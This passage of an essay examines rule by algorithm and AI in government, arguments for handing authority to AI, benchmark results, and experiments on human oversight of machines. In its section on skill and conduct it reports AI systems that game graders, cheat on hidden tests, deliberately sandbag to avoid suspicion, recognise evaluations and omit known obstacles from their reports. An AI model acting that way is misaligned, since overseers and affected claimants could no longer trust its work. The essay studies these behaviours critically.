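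Danaher considers rule by algorithm a threat, but he doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle their algorithmic systems. He holds that results and procedures both matter, because caring only about results could justify mistreating a witness to get a more accurate verdict, and caring only about procedure could justify a respectful process that clearly led to disaster. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office catch evaders, and he thinks a carefully designed one might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces. Those gains have to be weighed against the loss of understanding.

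Danaher says that if citizens are moral equals, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors that a government's program uses. A tax office would fall short of this if it said only that its program picks out the people most likely to be cheating. Danaher is pessimistic about giving citizens this ability, because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, and a program that has learned its own rules may be impossible to explain in words. Most programs are also built on top of others, so even their designers may not understand the whole system.

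He doesn't think a human reviewer would solve the problem. A reviewer who can't interpret the program can't second-guess it, and if she can interpret it, other citizens have to trust her account, which brings back rule by experts. He also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems. But in the mixed human and computer chess teams of the time, top players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often, so he fears that citizens would end up deferring to their assistants.

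The demand for understanding is the weak part of the argument, because human government is opaque too, as Coglianese and Lai point out. Few voters could explain how their central bank sets interest rates. Danaher replies that this opacity is a compromise we should escape if we can. That is reasonable, but it is an objection to any opaque government, whether people or machines run it.

A refused claimant doesn't need an account of how the officer's brain or the model works. He needs to know which rule the office applied, what facts it relied on and what evidence would change the result. Language models can now write explanations of this kind, though a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. People also invent reasons after the fact, so models and people differ here in degree, and possibly not by much.

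An explanation is little use unless somebody has to respond when the claimant disputes it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right would address much of Danaher's worry, provided whoever hears the dispute is free to disagree with the program.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that shows how an office could undermine that freedom. An AI tool would read the transcripts and documents in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The tool was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagreed, they would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing with the tool would therefore be much less trouble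 for the referee, even though the claimant would receive a ruling with the referee's name on it.

Danaher's argument therefore counts heavily against a machine that nobody can question, but much less against one that applies rules made by elected representatives and whose rulings people can challenge before someone with time to listen. Participation is the harder requirement to meet, because a good appeals system gives claimants a say in their own cases but not in what the rules should be.

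### Whether there is a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for giving claimants not only an appeal but a right to have a human decide their case in the first place. He concludes that none of them supports such a right in general.

Accuracy is one ground for deciding who should hold authority, and it can easily favor AI systems over people. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower hit rate.

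Another ground is people's interest in taking part and offering reasons. This is a strong case for a hearing, but an office could hold one and still let a program weigh what was said. A related complaint is that machines treat people as members of categories instead of reasoning about them as individuals. Officials do this too, particularly when they are rushed. The remaining ground is the effect on society, including on who holds power. That may be a reason to restrict a whole system, but it is an odd basis for a right that each person claims separately.

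Huq also doubts that we can separate human from machine decisions as cleanly as the right requires. People choose what a program should predict and which data it learns from, so they are always involved at some stage, and he suggests that the real issue is when. He proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claimants it gives an 80% chance of being eligible really are eligible. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equal treatment.

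He takes the most awkward case for his own argument from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A better check would have helped Taylor, but no check is perfect, and she needed someone willing to believe that the computer was wrong. Her case supports giving people access to a person after a decision more than having a person make every decision.

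The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads Huq as concluding that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers demand a human in the loop most strongly where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in those fields. This is less puzzling if lawmakers also have legitimacy in mind, because higher stakes make it more important who has the right to decide, as well as who would decide best.

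Others defend human decisions more readily. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from how badly people decide. They think decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Shany (2023) compares the proposed right with how earlier human rights won acceptance. A right can pass this historical test even if it fails Huq's, which requires it to follow from first principles.

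Huq's position is less permissive than it first appears, because he would keep machines out of decisions that have no measurable outcome to predict and those that require ethical or morally charged judgements. Deciding how much pain makes a person unable to work requires such a judgement. A legislature could try to settle the question in advance and have a program apply the answer, but legislatures tend to write phrases like "unable to do substantial work" and let officers work out the meaning case by case. A program that rules on 100,000 claims also has to give the phrase a meaning, and it applies the same one to every claim, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. Many individual rulings therefore include a small governing decision, which Huq's exception would reserve for people.

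In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy those who judge should also be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be tried for theft, but a program could not, however accurate it was, and no election or right of appeal would change that. The argument is persuasive about prison sentences and much less so about adding up income. It also somewhat overstates how well existing institutions meet this standard, since a well-paid judge who rules on disability benefits is unlikely ever to apply for them.

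### The case for handing over

Few of these writers have in mind a machine that is wiser than people about which goals to pursue. The blogger Matthew Adelstein does in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He thinks AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones.

Adelstein argues that evolution didn't design people to be good, but developers can try to design AI that way, so there may be no limit to how honest or compassionate it could become. AI would also be more intelligent than people and fast enough to handle crises that develop too quickly for them. Adelstein adds that nearly every past society did terrible things that seemed normal at the time, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. We may already be making such a mistake about the suffering of wild animals, which most people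 have never thought about, and we may make another about conscious digital minds if anybody creates them.

Adelstein argues against a compromise in which AI advises and people decide, on the grounds that people ignore moral advice they dislike. Most people who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, keep eating it. An adviser could talk us out of only the errors we least mind giving up, so a human veto would block the AI where its judgement was most valuable. Similarly, giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play.

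Adelstein doesn't want to hand authority to today's systems. An AI would first need to show that it had no hidden aims, was good at philosophy, and had stable preferences but would revise its values for good reasons. It would also have to be vastly more intelligent than people and have done well at something less important, such as running a company. Rival companies' systems might have to agree on a plan before it took effect, to stop one company from seizing power. People might also keep the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to the machines.

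This argument is much better than the claim that computers are cleverer than politicians, and someone who accepts its conditions can't dismiss it as reckless. The chess example doesn't settle much, though, because voters, unlike chess players, disagree about what counts as success. Carlsen's skill also gives him no right to move the pieces in a stranger's game.

It is also unclear how anyone could verify that the conditions hold. We can test a system on mathematics because we can check a proof. But philosophers disagree about the moral questions that matter most here, so a system that gave a startling answer might be right or might have made a sophisticated mistake. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, Adelstein estimates a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even if that isn't possible,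 he expects AI to come closer to those answers than people would. His estimate implies a 40% chance that the full expertise Plato's argument requires is out of reach.

Adelstein has another argument that doesn't depend on expertise. If digital minds are conscious and their interests matter, they may deserve political rights. They could easily outnumber people, so majority rule would give them most of the power. Refusing them the vote would then be undemocratic. Estlund's question doesn't apply here, because the digital minds would hold power for the same reason any citizen does, rather than because they claimed to be correct.

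Software is easy to copy. In a country with 50 million voters, a company able to run 51 million copies of one program could win every election if each copy had a vote. One person, one vote works partly because nobody can quickly create millions of new adults. In a discussion on Forethought's site, a reader objected that powerful owners would create digital voters to serve their own interests, and that whoever could rewrite those minds would control every institution at once. Adelstein answered that an AI controlled by a corporation wouldn't be virtuous, so it wouldn't meet his conditions. The reader replied that a company could make its AI virtuous until the handover and change it afterwards. That seems right, so control over later changes to the system matters at least as much as its character when it takes office.

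### Whether voters could delegate to a machine

Adelstein notes that we already hand over power whenever we elect a representative. We also let central banks set interest rates and judges interpret laws, and most people accept this. *Forethought*'s podcast with him raises the possibility of elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude".

Suppose a country chose an AI president by referendum, for a four-year term and with powers listed in a constitution. The president would have to answer the legislature's questions, and the legislature could remove it. Estlund's objection to the legitimacy of its authority would not apply, because the president would be elected. Danaher's would apply only if its answers were incomprehensible. Huq's exception for moral judgements and the argument about trading places would still give voters reasons to choose someone else, but it is less obvious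 that they would make the choice invalid, since voters are free to choose badly. Governments can also appoint AI systems to office, as Albania did when it named one a minister in 2025.

It matters who delegates authority to an AI system. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature's power is delegated by the people, so it can't hand lawmaking to anyone else. If he was right, a parliament could let a program process claims under parliament's own rules, but only the people could let the program write the rules. They would also need to know what they were approving, and a vote for "modernised benefits administration" is hardly consent to let a company's software decide who counts as disabled.

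Another problem with a permanent handover is that most of the people it would govern haven't been born. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He worked out from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and proposed that laws and constitutions lapse after that time. Madison thought this impractical and pointed out that one generation may take on debts for improvements that mainly benefit the next.

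Madison made the stronger practical argument, and nearly every country now binds later voters to some extent. Germany's constitution even forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. But that rule protects the power of later Germans to choose, while a permanent handover would take that power away. It is hard to see how a majority in 2035 could have the right to do this to voters in 2085, since its own right to decide rests on the idea that people should be able to choose the government they live under.

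This objection doesn't apply to a handover that voters can reverse, and Adelstein says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. But he questions why power that starts with people and may pass to AI is safer than power that starts with AI and may pass back. The reason is that people can give up power whenever they like, but can then recover it only if the machine cooperates or they can force it to. A sceptical commenter on the essay calls reversibility illusory for this reason. Adelstein would train the AI to worry about lock-in, which might work, but the people's right would then depend on the machine's good character.

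The podcast also discusses whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Otherwise, the reasoning goes, we might take power back for bad reasons, just when the machine was about to do something right but unpopular. But Odysseus bound only himself, and his crew untied him once the ship was out of earshot. A country could copy him by requiring two votes, held a year apart, before it removed an AI official. This would guard against panic without binding later generations.

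### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies quarrelled over these questions in late 2026. In early November, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that people should always control the future and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). He rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems decide to reward. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

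On 25 November the news site Axios reported that both remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, Axios's sources said some employees associated with the company's head, Dario Amodei, agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has consistently argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine oversight.

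Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if this were true, he argued, it would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

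He then distinguished governing from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating such tasks would save many lives, but he might want limits where AI builds its own successors, where jobs disappear too fast or where people can't trust AI's work on making AI safe. He also thought people would want to keep doing some things themselves even if machines did them better. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

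The evidence against Amodei is suggestive at most. Axios relied largely on unnamed sources, though it told *Newsweek* that it stands by the story (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios also cited an old Anthropic slide that mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) attributes the slide to the co-founder Jared Kaplan and shows that the phrase appears in brackets, inside a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. The phrase could be a proposal or a joke.

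Axios also cited Amodei's own words. Head Topics' Japanese summary, *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論*, reports that he spoke favourably in a February 2026 *New York Times* interview about leaving some important decisions on life and safety to AI. That could fit his distinction, since a car that brakes for a child makes such a decision. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. Among several possible futures, it mentions an economy in which AI systems give people resources for what the systems judge worth rewarding, by a standard ultimately derived from human values. Altman's remark about tasks worthy of reward looks like a reference to this passage. Amodei raised the idea of such an economy without recommending it, but deciding who gets what is a clear case of governing. However, Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026),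 a repost of Axios's follow-up, notes his earlier remark that people will often want to stay in charge even where they decide worse.

None of the executives defended government by AI. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words. They disagreed mostly about what other people privately believe. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the idea a "silent consensus" and extremely common in AI safety circles, but added that some people who hold it think it is good and others don't. The idea that humans will hand over authority is a forecast, and someone can make it with dread. Nor can it substitute for consent, because people who lose control little by little, as in gradual disempowerment, haven't delegated anything.

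Amodei's comparison with autocracy is good but not exact. Autocracy is wrong mainly because nobody chose the autocrat and nobody can remove him. An AI official with a fixed term, whom voters could dismiss, would not be an autocrat. To exclude that official too, Amodei would have to appeal to self-determination and argue that a people governed by something outside it no longer governs itself, even if it voted for the arrangement. That is close to the argument about judges who can't trade places with the accused. The view is respectable, but it needs a fuller defence than it received in a post on X.

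An AI can also gain authority without holding office. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* (June 2026) quoted the researcher Joshua Achiam's complaint about the document that sets out Claude's values. He thought its many agreeable provisions might together give Claude a mandate to make ethical decisions about whom to grant power. An AI that millions of officials and managers consult could have much influence this way, and voters could not remove it.

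Obsolete raises a different objection, that no public voted to build a technology meant to replace its labour. It quotes Amodei as saying in February that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's values, but not yet, because legislation is too slow. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that efficiency never justifies sacrificing legitimacy. In September he was more open to joint oversight by several elected governments, though he expected it to take years. His November post leaves the choice of which tasks to automate to society, governments, companies and consumers, rather than to any single decision-maker. But a company that releases a system able to do most office work imposes burdens on people who had no part in the choice. The executives who released the system made that governing decision, since the system itself only does tasks.

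## Tests of how capable and how reliable AI systems are

By December 2026, AI systems had passed so many tests that it was hard to call them unskilled at short tasks with checkable answers. Other doubts about their competence, about rare cases, wrong aims and unnoticed faults, remain more plausible, and some of the year's results strengthened them.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how AI handles unfamiliar tasks. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and guess the goal by experimenting before they can win. People with no preparation solved all 135 games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, called it the only test of its kind that AI had not yet mastered.

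The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.37%, partly because of how the test is scored, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The score for a level is the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1% rather than 10%. Scores have risen a lot since March.

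| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and software condenses older material when there is too much of it. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only in the adapted setup.

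OpenAI itself produced the adapted score for July, after ARC Prize had given its model 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game under the official rules, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once the company turned on two settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair because nobody designed them for the test and any customer can use them, but ruled out software built around the test itself. Excluding such software makes sense because in March, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built helper program scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

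An agency choosing a system should probably care more about the adapted score, since it would buy the model with its memory. But that score measures the whole setup, not just the model. With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in the adapted setup and 17.5% in the standard one, so two ministries could use the same model and have very different systems.

These results answer the old objection that a machine can only repeat what it has seen before. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median leaves out people who didn't finish the level, which makes the comparison fairly demanding. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

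ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is generally intelligent, and notes that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The player has to find a goal that a designer has already set. An agency has no preset goal to find when it decides how much pain makes a person unable to work.

### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for easy questions that good models get wrong. They started from embarrassing model mistakes that people had posted on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions of each kind. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

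A question qualified only if people could answer it easily without special knowledge and a wrong answer from a model would look absurd. At least one of five models then in use also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 544 questions, in families of four close variants.

The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants in a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could reach 100% when given several chances, so their main weakness was dependability. Among all 18 models, the gap between best and dependable performance ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

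The test is biased against the models because it uses questions that some model had already failed. Its results therefore don't show that a leading model fails 14% of ordinary easy tasks. People would presumably also lose some points if they had to be right every time. The seed questions date from May and June, so the best models were answering nearly all of them correctly within about six months.

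The single-try figure is a fair guide for chatbot users, who can ask again if they notice a silly answer. But a man claiming benefits for a bad back gets one ruling from the agency, and he can't know whether a second run would have paid him. Another claimant with the same back problem and slightly different wording on the form might get the opposite result. That is unfair to one of them however good the agency's average is, and the agency would struggle to defend it on appeal, because no relevant difference between the cases explains the opposite outcomes. So the dependable figure is the one to use for a system with authority over people.

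Small error rates also add up within a single case. Suppose a program reads each payslip correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It would read all twelve monthly payslips correctly for only about 69% of claimants (0.97^12).

Office work shows a similar gap. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, spent on medical transport in California. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its overall accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed every attempt at the other questions, to 92.5%, if it failed only one attempt in five at each.

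The occasional errors are easier to deal with. The office can run the program five times on each claim and send any claim that gets different results to an officer. This doesn't catch errors the program makes the same way every time, such as always misreading one kind of form.

Human officers are also inconsistent, which is one reason formulas did so well in the studies that followed Paul Meehl's. A fair human baseline would be how often officers give the same ruling when they unknowingly judge the same file twice, some weeks apart.

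Models make mistakes most often in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. More time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about things people see easily, also found consistent weaknesses. Yet models beat people on some visual questions. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can work out where things are in a scene after something moves. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relative position, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of questions about what lies within a certain distance, compared with 71.3% for people. These gaps are only a rough indication because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People mostly went wrong by answering as if nothing had moved.

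An office that works from typed forms has less to fear from poor eyesight than one that assesses photographs of injuries.

### Tests on legal decisions

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a governing decision rather than an operating task such as a game or spreadsheet. They reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an invented appeal in a war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy swayed the judges, but precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done. Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but this didn't work.

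The case had four versions, and only about eight judges saw each one, so this is weak evidence that judges disregard precedent. It also can't show who judged better, because that depends on how much weight precedent deserves.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a dispute with a legally correct answer. GPT-5 reached that answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same dispute in an earlier experiment reached it 52% of the time.

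If a judge's job is to apply the law as written, the machine did much better. Someone who wants judges to bend a rule that would produce a cruel result could see the same figures as a warning. But sympathy can also introduce prejudice, because judges may sympathise more easily with some people than with others. How much discretion judges should have is itself a governing decision, and a legislature would need to make it before it could say which of the two had scored better.

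Older models did badly on a test that required them to write full judgments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4.1, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average they got 72% of the facts right, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. The examiners thought the models were less precise than a competent human candidate should be, even on formulaic questions of interpretation.

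Newer models would almost certainly do better. The examiners also noted that a layperson could have mistaken the best answers for professional judgments, and this may remain true even as scores improve. A tired officer will have more trouble spotting bad reasoning in a polished ruling than in a clumsy one. Some newer tests guard against this. Harvey LAB-AA, which sets legal assignments based on several documents, gives no credit on its main measure for work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

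A more modest use of AI models would leave the ruling to a person. Many legal standards depend on what a reasonable person would do or understand, but courts rarely measure what ordinary people think a reasonable person would do or understand. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether models can approximate ordinary people's views on negligence, consent and the meaning of contracts, and treats whether AI should judge anyone as a separate question. If models can do this, a judge could use one much like an opinion poll, provided someone keeps checking its answers against those of real people.

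### Skill and conduct

An AI system that can do a job well may still do something else. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically and get the same test scores.

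*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

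The team did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. In both cases it usually sided with the grader against the company's leaders. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

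This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the habit, but not that today's products have it, because these versions of o3 were unfinished and the experiments covered only coding. However, Højmark and colleagues list signs of it in newer systems. METR, an outside evaluator, caught GPT-5.6 Sol putting code into its submissions to extract information about hidden tests. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model tested in the same way. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

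A benefits agency could create the same problem by scoring its program on how few of its rulings are overturned on appeal. The program could reduce reversals by ruling correctly, or by denying benefits to people who seem unlikely to appeal. A more capable program would be better at both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

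### From the test to the office

Models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. A model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion, but if it does, its score may not show how it behaves in real use.

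In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. The report also found that both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In a benefits office, such a model could summarize a claim without mentioning that the medical records never loaded.

A program can get a perfect score on an honest test and still make many errors in use. If it gets 544 independent test cases right, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/544, or 0.55%, which would allow up to about 550 wrong rulings in 100,000 claims. To show with the same confidence that the program errs less than once in 10,000 claims, the agency would need about 30,000 test cases without a mistake. It would also have to draw those cases from the same mix of people, illnesses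 and bad scans that the program will handle in use, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or its settings.

An agency can get closer to real conditions with a silent trial, in which the program rules on every incoming claim but only the officers' rulings count. The trial uses the real mix of cases and gives the program fewer clues that it is being tested. It can't reproduce how people will respond once the program's rulings take effect. Claimants and their lawyers will learn which phrases get a claim approved, and officers may stop reading the files as closely.

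## Experiments on people who check machines

An agency can't easily tell from its own files how many of a program's mistakes its officers catch, because it rarely knows which rulings were wrong. Researchers instead recruit people to decide cases with known answers, assign some to work alone and others to work with a machine, and count the errors that get through.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted every result into Hedges' g to put different tests, such as one of doctors and one of students, on the same scale. Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A g of 0.2 usually counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

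People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people working alone, but only about 41% of the stronger party's results alone. The second comparison is slightly harsh, because the researchers identify the stronger party after seeing the scores, whereas an office has to choose beforehand.

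The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled papers found both effects using the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. On photographs of birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

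Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for the usual plan of buying a program because it outperforms the staff and then having the staff check it. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations of people and AI they studied.

The type of work mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, as an officer does in granting or refusing a claim, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). The combination did slightly better than either alone when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. An officer and a program may therefore work better together on writing the letter that explains a ruling than on making the ruling.

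Vaccaro and colleagues note that many of these experiments scored only overall accuracy, which can hide the value of a person who prevents rare but very damaging errors.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using almost entirely different studies. Their October 2026 run covered 420 papers.

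| Comparison (Hedges' g) | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Excluding the most unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 review, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but they can't show that adding a person improves on the AI alone, which is the premise of a rule requiring human approval.

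AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 review. OpenAI models found the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, and an Anthropic model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later ones, and found no wrong figures in the extracted results. The three researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

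The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments. Because peer review takes time, many of the models tested are older than those an agency could buy today. Newer models would probably increase the loss on decision tasks, since more people would be checking a model that performs better than they do.

### Trusting too much and too little

Two opposite habits could explain why people spoil a good machine's results. One is automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students took it, even though instruments they knew to be accurate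 contradicted the aid.

The opposite habit is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's good advice after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments. In some of them, people used business students' applications to estimate how well the students had done. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They forgave human mistakes more easily than the model's.

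People don't necessarily dislike algorithms from the start. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which lay people who hadn't seen the algorithm fail made estimates and forecasts. These participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

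In the oversight formula, automation bias lowers *c*, the share of errors an overseer corrects, and algorithm aversion raises *w*, the share of correct answers she overturns. The same officer could have both problems. She might approve a hundred polished rulings without reading them closely, then see one absurd refusal and overrule sound ones for the next week.

### Risk scores and the people who read them

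A risk score estimates how likely something bad is, for example that a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court. Some US judges see such scores when deciding whom to release. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) showed defendants' profiles and scores to people recruited online and asked them to estimate the risk themselves. Participants were 36% more likely to estimate above the score for black defendants than for white ones, and 22% less likely to estimate below it. So a score that is fair to two groups by itself can still lead to unfair results once people adjust it.

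Green and Chen tested different ways of presenting the score in a larger experiment later that year, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In one part, 1,156 people each estimated 40 real defendants' risk of being rearrested before trial or missing a court date. In another, 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Some participants saw no score. Others saw the score as a plain number, as an answer already filled in, with an explanation, or only after making their own estimate. Another group saw the plain number and learned after each case what had happened.

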